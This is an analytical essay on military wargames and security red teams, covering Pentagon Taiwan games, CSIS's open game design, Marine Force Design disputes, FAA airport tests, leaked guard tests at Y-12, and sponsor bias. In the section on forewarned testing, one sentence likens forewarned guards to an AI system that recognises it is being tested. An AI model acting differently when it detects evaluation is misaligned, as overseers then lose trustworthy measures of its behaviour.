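The game tested the first version of the Joint Warfighting Concept, which the Pentagon meant as a guide to how all the services would fight together. The Pentagon would not name the game, but a defence official said one scenario was a battle for Taiwan, according to Defense One's *‘It Failed Miserably’* (2021).

Hyten said blue's approach had two faults. Blue expected its forces to have all the information they needed, as American forces had since the 1991 Gulf War, but it lost access to its networks almost immediately. It also gathered its ships and aircraft so that they could support one another, which made them easy targets for long-range missiles. The first version had no way to combine forces to strike while keeping them dispersed to survive, "and that's why it failed", Hyten said (Defense News, *Hyten explains new acquisition directives to industry*, 2021).

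The Joint Chiefs reworked the concept and called the new version Expanded Maneuver. In July 2021 Hyten issued directives to the services on four problems: supplying forces under attack, coordinating long-range fire, linking command networks and keeping an information advantage. The Joint Chiefs kept their concept, as Joint Forces Command had in 2002, but they did admit that the first version had lost and explain why.

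Hyten did not explain how red cut off blue's networks. Red may have used methods that China really has, or the control cell may have ruled that the networks were down. Either could make a useful game, but only the first would be evidence about China's abilities. According to Breaking Defense's *COVID Delays Joint Warfighting Concept*, Hyten also said that only one of four planned events for the concept had taken place, and that pandemic restrictions had made it "less than satisfactory". If he meant the October game, some of blue's trouble may have come from those restrictions.

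Some defence commentators dismissed the defeat because American teams often lose wargames. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Confronting Chaos* (2021) that this one mattered because the Pentagon had spent years developing the concept and intended it to shape the future force.

### Who gains from a public defeat

Twenty years earlier, critics had complained that blue won too easily. Haffa and Patton (2001), who had played on both sides and served as neutral assessors in the services' annual games, wrote in *Wargames* that blue generally won. They also warned against using games to champion programmes in budget battles. The Navy and Marine Corps, for instance, eagerly played scenarios in which American forces could not use bases on land and had to attack from the sea. The Army and Air Force were far less interested, and few Air Force players argued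 for buying more long-range aircraft at the expense of short-range fighters.

A service can also use a red victory to support a budget request, if it can show that blue loses without the weapon the service wants. In 2019 David Ochmanek, an analyst at RAND, said that in games against Russia and China the United States "gets its ass handed to it". The article that quoted him had a headline about a $24 billion fix. Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, a senior Air Force planner, said in 2021 that in his service's games "we were losing faster". Hyten made his announcement at the launch of an industry association's technology institute, where he asked companies to speak up when military bureaucracy got in their way.

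Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023), in *The First Battle of the Next War*, collected several of these statements and judged that many of the reported results "appear self-serving", because they support programmes favoured by the agency that ran the game. They added that even an honest report of a defeat can mislead, because designers of classified games often choose especially hard cases to test the limits of American forces, and may set the war twenty years in the future. A "loss" may also mean heavy casualties rather than the fall of Taiwan.

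The charge fits Hyten only partly. He wanted the services to be ready to fight under the revised concept by 2030 with many of the weapons they already had, and he was about to retire. Hinote was criticising the Air Force's own preferred way of fighting. Both men's warnings could still help to justify new spending, but an officer who had found a dangerous weakness would naturally ask for money to fix it, so the request cannot show whether the warning is sound. To test the warning, people with no stake in the programme need to see the game's assumptions, change them and play again.

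### How CSIS built an open game

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, tried to make this possible. With a grant from the Smith Richardson Foundation, its researchers designed a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, using only unclassified data. They ran it 24 times and published the method with the results.

CSIS did not appoint one permanent red commander. The players included a core group who had helped design the game and knew its weapons well, and outsiders who brought new strategies. Each team also had an operations officer from the staff, who helped fit the team's intentions to the rules. The American team on 5 August 2022 included analysts from two other think tanks, according to Army Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* (2022).

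Each turn covered three and a half days, which let players get through several weeks of war in a day. They acted as military commanders, so they could not surrender or use nuclear weapons. Between runs, CSIS varied political conditions such as whether Japan let American aircraft fight from its bases.

CSIS required the Chinese team to invade and worked out the results of its opening bombardment beforehand. Neither side could use abilities that its country had not demonstrated or made concrete plans to field. The players could use limited cyberattacks, for example to cut the power at some ports, but the game left out attacks on military command systems. It therefore did not test what happens when blue loses its networks, as it did in the October 2020 game, and its results neither confirm nor contradict Hyten's account.

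CSIS settled combat by rules and dice wherever it could, and left umpires to judge only situations that the rules had not foreseen. Some rules came from history, such as the rate at which armies had landed troops in Normandy and the Falklands. Others came from estimates of how well weapons work. To find how many supersonic missiles would hit a group of warships, the team made four assumptions:

- 15 per cent of the missiles malfunction.
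- The ships fire two interceptors at each of the rest. Each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of success, so together they stop 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent.
- Last-ditch defences and jamming stop 70 per cent of those that get through.
- 10 per cent miss because their guidance fails.

Together these leave 0.85 × 0.09 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 2 per cent of the missiles. A salvo of 25 should therefore score about half a hit on average. In the game, a player rolls a twenty-sided die for each salvo. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, 7 to 13 means one, 14 to 17 means two and 18 or 19 means three, while a 20 destroys the whole group. Even without the 20s, the average is slightly more than one hit, about double what the stated percentages imply.

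CSIS added a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic error on each side, which explains the roll of 20 but not the rest of the gap. The team may have included another factor without describing it. The harsher table may also be more accurate, since the team itself thought the figure for interceptors was optimistic. Either way, a sceptic can substitute a milder table and see whether American ships still sink in large numbers, which nobody outside the Pentagon can do with the October 2020 game.

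Cancian and colleagues argue that secrecy also protects bad data from scrutiny, in reply to officials who might object that a game without classified data is bound to be wrong. Before the Air Force sent one type of air-to-air missile to Vietnam, it predicted from classified tests that 92 per cent would hit, but only 13 per cent did in combat. CSIS also had to keep some of its own game's models private until officials had reviewed them, because one of the researchers held a security clearance.

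### When red won

The base scenario used the assumptions CSIS thought most likely. In the other scenarios, the researchers changed assumptions to favour one side or to test an extreme case.

| Scenario | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Base | 2 Chinese defeats, 1 stalemate turning against China |
| Pessimistic for the United States | 3 Chinese defeats, 7 stalemates turning against China, 2 undecided, 3 turning in China's favour |
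| Optimistic for the United States | 2 Chinese defeats |
| Taiwan fights alone | Chinese victory |
| "Ragnarok" | Chinese victory |

The report gives the number of pessimistic runs as 19 in one place and 18 in another, but the outcomes it lists add up to only 15. The missing runs probably don't change the main finding, because none of the pessimistic runs ended in a clear Chinese success, according to the report.

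The researchers designed the Ragnarok scenario to find out what China would need to win against American intervention. They kept Japan neutral, so American fighters could not use its bases, and removed the threat from American bombers. CSIS identified what the defence of Taiwan depended on by removing blue's capabilities until red could win. This was the reverse of what Anderson and Dilegge say happened in Millennium Challenge 2002.

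Blue's victories came with heavy losses. In every base run the United States lost two aircraft carriers, between 7 and 20 other large warships, and between 168 and 372 aircraft, most of them on the ground. China lost 138 large ships on average, including 90 per cent of its amphibious fleet. A participant could therefore have accurately reported that American forces suffered badly, even though Taiwan had not fallen.

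In one run, a team playing China tried to defend the Chinese coast while invading Taiwan, and lost its invasion fleet in the first turn. If CSIS had played only that game, it might have concluded that an invasion was hopeless, but other teams playing China found much better plans.

The study also recommended making long-range anti-ship missiles the top procurement priority. In every base run, the United States used up its entire stock of about 450 of its best anti-ship missiles within a week. But the study also shows how much this advice depends on one doubtful assumption, that another missile, which the United States owns in the thousands, can also hit moving ships. CSIS removed that ability in all the pessimistic runs, and China did better.

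### Blockades and nuclear weapons

CSIS later studied a Chinese blockade of Taiwan rather than an invasion. *Lights Out?*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, reports on 26 games and concludes that a blockade would not be a cheap or low-risk option for Beijing.

In 21 of these games, the researchers fixed how far each side could escalate, according to a copy of the report published by The Republic of Agora (2025). At the lowest level, China used only non-military forces such as its coast guard. At the highest, the United States could strike the Chinese mainland. The limits let the researchers compare the two sides' strength at each level, but a real blockade would be unlikely to stay at one level. The researchers therefore also ran five free-play games, in which players could escalate as they chose.

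The teams were mostly reluctant to escalate but did so anyway, according to Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025). At the higher levels of escalation, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and China often lost more. Combining fixed and free games is a sensible way to deal with the problem of scripting, because the fixed games are easier to compare and the free ones show whether players would stay within the limits.

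In January 2026 the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, published a game about a war between the United States and China that could turn nuclear. Its 15 players came from policy, politics and defence, and the red and blue teams each acted as a committee giving strategic advice. Three of the study's questions were about when a side would first use nuclear weapons, how far the exchange could escalate and how the war could end. The fourth was which capabilities and policies would enable America to prevail. A government could reasonably want to know that, but the wording implies that some set of capabilities would be enough, and a game built around it is likely to produce a list of capabilities to buy.

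### Force Design 2030

The US Marine Corps went further than most in acting on lost games, and critics dispute whether the games supported its changes. General David Berger commanded the Marines in the Pacific from 2016 to 2018. According to Defense News' *Marine wargames offer a look at the future and fuel dissent* (2024), he later said that games he watched in those years had convinced him the Corps would lose to China unless it changed. He recalled thinking, "If we don't change something, the same result is going to happen every time."

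Berger became head of the Corps in 2019 and published Force Design 2030 in March 2020. The plan cut all the Corps' tanks and most of its cannon artillery to pay for missiles, drones and small units that could fight from islands within range of Chinese weapons.

Paul Van Riper, who had commanded red in Millennium Challenge 2002, was among the retired generals who objected. In 2022 he said that in the past "there would have been war games, there would have been field evaluations" before such drastic changes (quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy, 2022, *#Wargame Wednesday*). Tim Barrick, the wargaming director at Marine Corps University, answered in War on the Rocks that Berger had drawn on many reports from wargames, experiments and studies. But Barrick also criticized the process, in which a small group had framed the choices and the Corps received only one course of action.

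In Compass Points' chronology *Wargame Timeline*, critics of the plan claim that none of the games the Corps' own Wargaming Division ran before March 2020 supported the cuts. They also say that the teams planning the new force rejected an attempt to give them the results of earlier games. This doesn't necessarily contradict Berger, because at least one of the games he described was held at the Naval War College, in 2018.

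The two sides are also partly arguing about different questions. Berger's lost games were evidence that the old force was in trouble. They could not show that his proposed force would do better, or that the Corps could safely give up its tanks, unless somebody replayed them with the new force. Likewise, Hyten's defeat could not show that Expanded Maneuver would do better unless somebody replayed the game using that concept.

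Van Riper later made a more serious accusation. His *Flawed wargames imperil national security* cites three unnamed participants who say that the organisers shaped the Force Design games to suit Berger. One describes the attitude as "FD 2030 is the answer so now figure out how to employ it". A service that has chosen a force needs games about how to use it, so that could be a legitimate instruction, provided nobody then presents the games as evidence for the choice. Another statement describes a "clear desire to support and shape" the outcomes Berger preferred, which is harder to excuse if the statement is accurate.

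General Eric Smith, who succeeded Berger, replied that the games were only one part of a "virtuous cycle" of learning. The Corps' official account, *Wargaming Towards Victory in the Indo-Pacific* (Schmidt, 2023), also presents wargames as one basis for the change, alongside new technology and reorganisation. *Marine Force Design* (Work, 2023), a defence of the plan by a former deputy secretary of defense, argues that the changes were overdue and that the retired generals should stop opposing them.

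The Corps' answer is reasonable, because no service should redesign itself based on wargames alone, but it does not address the claim that somebody steered the games. Compass Points says that players had to sign non-disclosure agreements in 2020 and 2021 and that nearly all the reports are classified, so outsiders cannot determine whether that happened. Congress ordered an independent study of Force Design, and Van Riper asked that it be thorough and comprehensive.

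In the open CSIS games, Cancian and colleagues found that the Marines' new island-based regiments had some value, but recommended capping their number because of political and operational difficulties.

### Americans playing China

All these results depend on Americans making China's decisions. The usual danger is mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent sees a situation and weighs risks as you would. A strategic game described by Humpal (2022), in *A Red Army of Private Ryans*, ended in an exchange of intercontinental missiles and a long guerrilla war on Taiwan. Prominent American academics, officers and politicians played the leaders of both sides. Humpal uses the game to discuss China's willingness to strike first, but it is better evidence of what these players think Chinese leaders would do.

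Sullivan expects a red commander to know the enemy's doctrine and how the enemy has used its forces in training and in regional crises. Intelligence specialists like those on his teams are probably the best qualified to play China, but even they have little recent combat to study. China's last large war was against Vietnam in 1979, and its forces have changed greatly since then.

Good data on weapons does not solve this problem. Before the 1991 Gulf War, classified American models predicted 20,000 to 30,000 casualties, partly because they assumed that Iraqi troops would fight as competently as Soviet ones. Some outside analysts who looked at how Arab armies had fought Israel correctly expected far fewer. CSIS dealt with a similar uncertainty by varying the skill of China's landing forces, which had a large effect on the result.

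Changing the players reduces the effect of individual habits but not of beliefs the players share. In one of the three base runs, the Chinese team left bases in Japan alone, and in the other two it attacked them. Three teams of Americans playing China could disagree about that and still all misjudge how Beijing would weigh a war with Japan. Mirror-imaging therefore matters more for the blockade study's findings about escalation than for the finding that aircraft parked in the open are easy to destroy.

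Americans who play red may also predict blue better than a real enemy would. Hyten invited his audience to imagine what China, with more people and "probably even more focus", had learned about American forces. He may be right, but his red team may have learned American habits by training in the same forces or working alongside the people it was trying to beat. Chinese officers would have to learn those habits from a distance, and would face the same risk of mirror-imaging when they played the Americans.

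## Security testers whose findings were ignored or undermined

Red teams also test defences already in use, such as those of airports, nuclear plants and computer networks. When a tester hides a fake bomb in a suitcase, the screener either finds it or lets it through, whereas the result of a wargame about Taiwan depends on somebody's estimate of how many missiles will hit.

Success is easier to observe in these tests than in a game, but the testers work under limits that a real attacker would not face. Their bombs are inert, and guards at nuclear sites fire lasers instead of bullets. Peter Stockton, a consultant to a watchdog group, told SecurityInfoWatch that organisers must be extremely careful to prevent live fire in such exercises, "because people have been killed before". For safety, somebody on the defending side often has to know about a test in advance. The US Energy Department calls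 these people trusted agents. If they warn others, the test measures only how the guards perform when forewarned. The same problem arises when an AI system recognises that it is being tested.

### Airport tests that changed little

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated airline security in the United States, set up a red team in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. Its four to eight agents travelled to airports at home and abroad and tried to get past security. The FAA's local offices also ran tests to enforce the rules on airlines, and designed them to be fair to the industry. Local staff put a fake device in an uncluttered bag, where an X-ray operator could easily see it, while the red team hid one among other objects, as a terrorist might.

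An airline that faces a penalty for failing can reasonably ask for a test that any competent screener should pass, but only a harder test shows whether a terrorist's bomb would get through.

Bogdan Dzakovic, who joined the red team in 1995, later alleged that FAA officials had suppressed its bad results to protect the airlines. He took his complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that receives whistleblower disclosures, and the office required the Transportation Department to investigate. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) explained in a letter to the President which of Dzakovic's charges the department's inspector general had upheld.

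The investigators agreed that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and so endangered the public. The team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, but the screening companies made no lasting improvement. FAA headquarters received the reports and sent airlines letters of correction, but it did not routinely copy them to the local offices responsible for following up, and it did not track whether anyone had fixed the faults. The red team's managers did not consider follow-up tests part of the team's job.

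The investigators did not find that anyone had deliberately suppressed results. It was hard for the team to tell suppression from neglect. For example, in 1996 the team planned 60 tests of X-ray screening for checked baggage at Frankfurt. Screeners missed the device in all of the first 13. After a pause of a few months to let the American airlines improve, screeners missed it in another 18, and Admiral Cathal Flynn, the FAA's head of security, ended the project. Dzakovic cited the lack of follow-up as evidence of a cover-up.

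Stopping early was reasonable in itself. With 31 misses in 31 attempts, the rule of thumb applied earlier to the bombers at Midway puts the highest plausible detection rate at about 10 per cent. Another 29 tests would hardly have changed what the FAA needed to do. The investigators also learned several things that nobody had told the red team. FAA officials had expected poor results and wanted to use them to persuade Congress to pay for better machines. After the tests, the FAA's regional manager trained the airlines' screeners with X-ray pictures of the bags they had missed, and urged German officials to adopt several layers of security.

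Dzakovic also claimed that the team had dropped types of test when failure rates were high. Investigators found from the team's statistics that it had continued all four of its main types of test to the end.

Dzakovic also said that at San Juan airport in 1998 an airline manager had excused a failed test by saying "When it gets this busy, we can't do security". According to Dzakovic, Leo Boivin, who managed the red team, then told him to stop testing and leave the remark out of his report. The colleague who had spoken to the airline manager could not recall the remark, and Boivin denied giving the instruction. The investigators could not substantiate the charge.

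The Special Counsel wrote that security had suffered equally whether officials had suppressed the findings or neglected them. That is true for passengers, but somebody outside the officials' control needs to receive the results if officials are hiding them, whereas a better tracking system may be enough if they are losing track of them. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over airport security after the attacks of September 2001, mainly improved the tracking, by creating a database of test results and a system for following up on recommendations.

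The TSA's head, Admiral James Loy, also kept all former members of the red team out of the new covert testing programme, and described this as a response to the mismanagement. The Special Counsel objected that the investigators had blamed managers above the team, and found the agency's response on accountability unreasonable. Dzakovic conceded that the TSA was "doing well" at sharing results, but thought it tested like an auditor rather than an adversary.

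This doesn't show that acting on the red team's reports would have prevented the September 11 attacks. Three of the team's four main types of test concerned checked baggage, whereas the hijackers carried small knives, which the rules then allowed in the cabin.

### Whether forewarning changed the airport results

In August 1999 Boivin told the team to contact the FAA's security manager at an airport before testing its CTX machines, which scan baggage for explosives. He said agents had often arrived to find a machine out of service or without a trained operator. According to Boivin, the agents did not reveal the exact date or time of the test. The instruction still contradicted the team's founding document, which Boivin had written and which required unannounced tests.

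Investigators found that the failure rate rose slightly after the instruction, so they saw no sign that the warnings had made airports look better. But the comparison was weak because, according to Dzakovic, most agents had ignored the instruction, and the team had switched during the same period to test objects that were harder to recognise. If a warning cut the failure rate from 60 to 40 per cent, but agents gave one on only a quarter of their trips, the average failure rate would fall by 5 points, and harder test objects could easily hide that change.

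Dzakovic's own evidence was even weaker. He cited two trips after the warnings began on which the screeners passed every test, but the investigators found that he had been on trips with the same result before the warnings.

Checking in advance also limited the tests to working machines, even if nobody at the airport misused the warning. When agents found a machine out of service, they recorded the visit as a "non-test". Excluding those visits is reasonable in a study of the machine, but a study of the airport's security should count them. If machines worked 70 per cent of the time and detected half of the devices when working, the team would report a detection rate of 50 per cent. A terrorist arriving on a random day would face a rate of 35 per cent, unless staff had another way to check the bags. Dzakovic said airlines had to have a manual back-up, but the investigators said that none existed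 for these machines at the time.

### A suspicious victory at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. In 2003 the security company Wackenhut supplied its guards. A live exercise cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so planners simulated most attacks on a computer and tested only some with real guards and mock attackers. Before an exercise on 26 June 2003, the simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of four attacks, but the guards won all four in the exercise.

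The site manager became suspicious and began an inquiry, then asked the Department of Energy's inspector general for help. The inspector general's office reported its findings in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). Two guards due to take part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. They denied that this had influenced their actions or their instructions to others. But the inspectors watched the simulations and saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. They concluded that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them.

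The manager could tell that the result was suspicious because he had a prediction to compare it with. If the guards had, say, a 20 per cent chance of defeating each of the two hardest attacks, and the outcomes were independent, their chance of defeating both was only 4 per cent. A result that unlikely justifies an inquiry, but it does not prove that somebody leaked the test, because the simulations may have underestimated the guards. The stronger evidence was that two guards had seen the scenarios.

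Jean Burleson, a senior vice president at Wackenhut, insisted there was "nothing wrong with what occurred", according to the Associated Press' *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*. He said the two guards were supervisors standing in for absent colleagues, who had reviewed the same material with other supervisors two weeks earlier. The company also argued that the exercise was meant to improve the computer simulations, not to surprise anyone, according to *U.S.: Nuclear Plant Cheated During Drill*, a news story reposted on an internet forum.

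Burleson's explanation may make the two supervisors look less guilty, but it makes the test look worse, because it means more people had known the scenarios for longer. The company's argument about the simulations has some merit. The site manager said guards had taken part in computer simulations for years, and the official purpose of the exercise was to collect realistic data for the site's security plan. But forewarned guards do not produce realistic data. If planners had accepted the four victories, they might have made the guards stronger in the simulations, and later simulations would have overrated them too.

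Burleson also said, probably correctly, that nobody would have raised the matter if the guards had lost, because everyone expected them to. Investigators who look only into surprising victories will miss a leak that helps guards repel an attack they were expected to repel.

### Older allegations and a second leak

The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors at Oak Ridge. Several described similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s, when other companies held the contract. In one exercise, in late 2000 or early 2001, managers had reportedly told guards which building the attackers would target, how many attackers there would be and where they would stage a diversion. Guards also described parking trucks where defenders could use them as cover, replacing scheduled guards with better ones, and disabling laser sensors by reversing the batteries or covering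 the sensors with Vaseline. More than 30 was the number of people interviewed, although the Associated Press reported it as the number of officers who described a long pattern of cheating.

Nobody had documents to support these accounts. Witnesses had linked two Wackenhut employees to the leaks, but both denied passing on secret information. They said the company trained guards to defend the most vulnerable areas, which were also the most likely targets in a test, so a guard might mistake good preparation for a leak. That could explain why guards had practised at the right building, but not how they knew the exact number of attackers. One of the employees acknowledged that guards had tampered with sensors years earlier, and said managers had dealt with it when they caught someone.

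Wackenhut had already changed how it started exercises. A company official acknowledged that armed standby guards had joined past exercises, which gave the defenders more people than normal. The company then began recording where everyone was at a given moment and starting exercises from those positions.

Wackenhut had money at stake. The plant paid the company $2.2 million in award fees and rated its work "outstanding" for the period that included the June exercise, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Guards at nuclear weapons plant were warned of terror exercise*. Wackenhut had also helped plan the exercise that tested its guards, and the inspectors asked the Energy Department to consider whether a company should help plan tests of its own guards.

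A similar issue arose at civilian nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) responded to a Greenpeace complaint that the industry had chosen Wackenhut, which also guarded some of the plants, to play the attackers in security exercises. This arrangement creates a conflict of interest even if nobody cheats, because the company's guards look worse when the attackers do better.

Burleson later admitted that "we had some issues" at Y-12, as quoted in the Southeast Missourian's *Critics security still issue at nuclear weapons plant*. Test information leaked at the site again in 2012. Federal inspectors came to test the guards after intruders broke into the complex that July. On the night of 29 August, an inspector found a copy of the next day's written test, with the answers, in a guard official's patrol vehicle.

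The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how the test reached the guards. The inspectors running the audit had sent it to the company that operated Y-12 to check the questions, because federal officials often lacked the detailed knowledge to do so. The operator forwarded it to the guard contractor, Wackenhut's successor WSI Oak Ridge, whose supervisors distributed it as study material. The supervisors denied any intention to cheat. The inspector general had no direct evidence against them but doubted their account, partly because the document was labeled "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key", as quoted in Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012). One officer had also warned by e-mail that guards should not have the questions with them during an audit, though he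 said he had meant only that the material was sensitive.

WSI Oak Ridge lost its contract. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Cheating on Energy Department guard force tests was widespread*, the plant's operator then offered to rehire all the guards, and nearly all accepted. A site that stores enriched uranium can't easily do without experienced guards, but the operator was the company that had shared the test.

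### Cyber findings that stayed with the wrong people

The US Defense Department's cyber red teams break into military networks at the request of the organisations that use those networks. Before each mission, the team and its host agree on rules of engagement, which specify the networks the team may attack and when it must stop. *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012), by the department's Office of Inspector General, covers teams from the Army, Navy, Air Force and National Security Agency. The auditors concluded that the teams had followed these rules. Most of the problems they found arose after the attacks, when the teams had to report the results.

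At an air base in New Mexico, an Air Force team briefed the commander on 28 findings but included only 14 in its written report, because the team's own commander did not think the others were significant enough. One omitted finding was that someone had stored information from a secret network on an unclassified one. This fault was serious, and whoever had to fix it might not have attended the briefing. No rule required a report to include every finding, though, and too many minor faults can distract readers from serious ones.

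In Kansas, an Air Force team briefed the chief information officer at the state's joint forces headquarters but wrote no report. The team had found diagrams of the secret network, including its internet addresses, in a shared folder on an unclassified network. The head of the communications branch did not learn of this finding, and the diagrams were still there when the auditors visited.

Even complete reports often went no further than the organisation the team had tested. The Joint Chiefs required the teams to send copies to other defence offices, which could look for the same weaknesses elsewhere. But the Army and Air Force teams had agreed with some of the organisations they tested not to share their reports, and the Navy team considered its reports internal. Army and Air Force officials wanted to keep outsiders from learning about the weaknesses.

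Their caution is understandable, since an attacker could use a list of unrepaired faults. A promise of confidentiality may also make commanders more willing to invite a red team, much as the Army's reluctance to score units at Fort Irwin may have encouraged honest training. But confidentiality also keeps other bases from learning that they have the same fault.

The assessed organisations had fixed 44 of the 59 vulnerabilities the auditors checked. The Kansas headquarters, which had no written report, had fixed 5 of 10, while the others had fixed 39 of 49, or about 80 per cent. This suggests that written reports help, but one headquarters is too small a sample to prove it. An Army office whose red team had produced a complete report fixed only one of its three vulnerabilities, and the staff responsible for tracking them had left. Other organisations lacked money, could not find a solution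 or assumed somebody had already fixed the fault. Staff at the New Mexico base received extra training on hiding their identity badges when they left the site, but many continued to display them.

The head of the Navy's cyber command agreed that his team should recommend a remedy for every vulnerability. But he said the team's main function was to create effects during exercises, and that other parts of the organisation had to coordinate repairs. That division of labour is reasonable if somebody is responsible for the repairs.

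Seven years later, nobody had that responsibility across the whole department, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020). Military organisations still did not consistently fix the faults that red teams found, or list the remaining ones in plans for later repair. Some had not assessed how the faults affected their missions, while others had not set aside resources or shared the reports with the right people. The public summary does not say how many faults were fixed, so readers can't tell from it whether the repair rate had improved since 2012.

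The Department of Defense had ten accredited cyber red teams by September 2019, but they could not meet every request. More teams would help to find faults but would not ensure that anyone fixed them, so the auditors recommended that the Secretary of Defense make one organisation responsible for reviewing all the reports, identifying shared weaknesses and ensuring that military organisations prioritised funding for the most urgent repairs. The Secretary's representative agreed, but 13 of the audit's 14 recommendations still required further action.

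## Why sponsors discount what the opposing force finds

A sponsor usually pays for a wargame after committing money and reputation to the plan under test, so a red victory is bad news for the person best placed to act on it. Other people also have reasons to soften the result, and a finding can be lost this way without anyone lying. A senior player may want a different game, the control staff have to finish on schedule, and the red players may have worked out what the sponsor hopes to hear.

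### Sponsors and the people they pay

Downes-Martin's *Your boss, players and sponsor* (2012) describes how senior people interfere with games, drawing on his work at the US Naval War College. He writes that sponsors too often arrive with an answer to advocate, or with a poorly thought-out solution to a problem nobody has stated.

In nearly every case of scientific fraud, the culprits thought they knew what answer honest work would give, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. The sponsor of a wargame may well meet all three conditions. An officer who has spent two years on a concept probably believes in it and may hope for promotion if it succeeds, and a second game with other players would go differently anyway.

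The first condition can distort a game even when the sponsor is honest. Somebody who is sure that a concept works will look for a mistake in the game when the concept loses, and will rarely look as hard when it wins. Many honest scientists work under the same conditions, so the conditions don't show that sponsors often commit fraud.

Military sponsors also change posts, usually every year or two, and sometimes only months after they commission a game. If the sponsor leaves before the analysts finish, the report goes to a successor who didn't request it. Downes-Martin therefore tells game directors to ask every sponsor, "When are you rotating out of here?" He adds that a weak director who gives in to bad advice is gambling that the sponsor will move on before discovering that the results are suspect.

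The people who run the game may depend on the sponsor for their next job, so Downes-Martin wants their organisation to have funds that the sponsor does not control. The risk is greater for a contractor, who can lose the client altogether, but there is little evidence that contractors have softened results. Anderson and Dilegge warned against contractors who work for a concept's developers, and Wackenhut helped to plan tests of its own guards at Y-12. Both are good reasons for concern, but neither shows how often contractors soften results.

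Contractors can also protect a product by being vague about it. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports that owners of a new technology are sometimes unwilling to commit to specific effects. If the maker of a jammer won't say how often it works, the umpire has to guess, and after a defeat the maker can say the umpire guessed wrong.

That work came from a group of experienced wargamers, some of them employed by defence contractors. Half the group listed ways somebody could deliberately make a game deceive its audience. The sponsor could lead the blue team, the concept's advocates could join the umpires, or control could use a simulation whose workings nobody can inspect. The group thought even deliberate deception often comes from people who believe they are right and want to avoid anything that might contradict them. The list is useful for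 checking a game's design, but it doesn't show how often organisers have done these things.

### Rank and the timetable

Senior players can change a game against the sponsor's wishes, even when the sponsor outranks them. In a game sponsored by a serving four-star officer, Downes-Martin watched a retired three-star officer who was leading a team redesign the game during play and seriously damage the results. The game's director lacked the skill and moral courage to object.

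Downes-Martin explains such behaviour partly by arguing that leaders lose specialist skills after years of managing other people, and that past success makes them overconfident. This is plausible, but he cites only a book on leadership and a magazine article to support it. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on this explanation, is that a director should meet candidates for senior roles while the game is still being designed, accept their good ideas, and appoint only those who agree to play the game as designed. If one of them still tries to change it during play, he advises the director to stop the game and call in the sponsor.

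The director's own superiors are harder to resist. If they order a change, Downes-Martin accepts that the director must make it, after warning them of the likely damage and telling them that the report will identify them as the source.

Control staff can reach the same result simply by running out of time. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla et al., 2004) catalogues the ways military games fail to meet their objectives. In an essay printed with the study, Robert Rubel of the Naval War College points out that Defense Department games end after a fixed number of days, unlike chess games, which last until checkmate. When play falls behind, the director usually skips ahead to the next phase, and the umpires have to assume decisions that the players never made. If blue is losing on Wednesday but has to practise occupying a city on Thursday, somebody must decide overnight that blue won. Rubel thought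 that few reports, if any, admitted to such distortions.

Haffa and Patton describe a milder case from an Air Force game about future weapons. The players' choices and some computer crashes left the modellers far behind. The lead assessor turned to what Haffa and Patton call the "MSU" model, short for "make stuff up", and used computer runs from before the game to estimate blue's losses in a massive cruise-missile attack on its bases. Haffa and Patton thought the estimate reasonable but somewhat favourable to blue. At the next morning's briefing the assessors could at least explain how they had reached it, so anyone who disagreed could challenge their reasoning.

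Haste also limits what sponsors learn after play ends. Weuve and colleagues warn that a sponsor's "quick look" at the results can become the only look, and the 2017 group found that few people read the full report, because they prefer the briefing given straight after the game. A general who only saw the slides will miss a note on page 40 of the report that red lost its missiles on the third day.

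These accounts support one another less than they seem to. Downes-Martin contributed to *Wargame Pathologies* and chaired the 2017 group, and Peter Perla, who wrote a standard book on wargaming, worked on both. Weuve and colleagues admit that their discussion began with failures they remembered from games they knew.

### Red players who guess what is wanted

The Defense Science Board included the red team's own behaviour among the causes of failure. A red team can lose its independence to the bureaucracy, but it can also give it up by "trying to figure out what the sponsor really wants". Members of the Board's task force said they had rarely received a clear objective when they served on red teams. Without one, a team is more likely to guess what the sponsor wants, because it has to choose its own question and it is safe to choose one whose answer will please the sponsor.

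Serving officers also have reason to be cautious, because they may later work for the people they are trying to beat. According to Weuve and colleagues, players often change their behaviour when officials from their own service are watching, or when they know who will read the report. Most professional games therefore have a rule against attributing remarks to individuals. The rule protects a player who criticises a plan aloud, but it gives less protection to a red commander, because everyone in the room knows who led the red side.

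But the Board found that a red team kept too far from the decision becomes marginal, and a team that rarely talks to blue looks like just another outside critic. A team that leaks its findings loses the trust of the people who could act on them. A red team may also be too weak to challenge blue, perhaps because it lacks money or good people, and then it produces nothing for the sponsor to discount.

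### Good reasons to doubt a red victory

A sponsor who refuses to abandon a concept after one defeat may be right. Suppose the sponsor is 80 per cent sure that the concept is sound. If a sound concept would lose 30 per cent of its games and a flawed one would lose 60 per cent, one red victory lowers the chance that the concept is sound to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 67 per cent. Three red victories in a row lower it to about 33 per cent.

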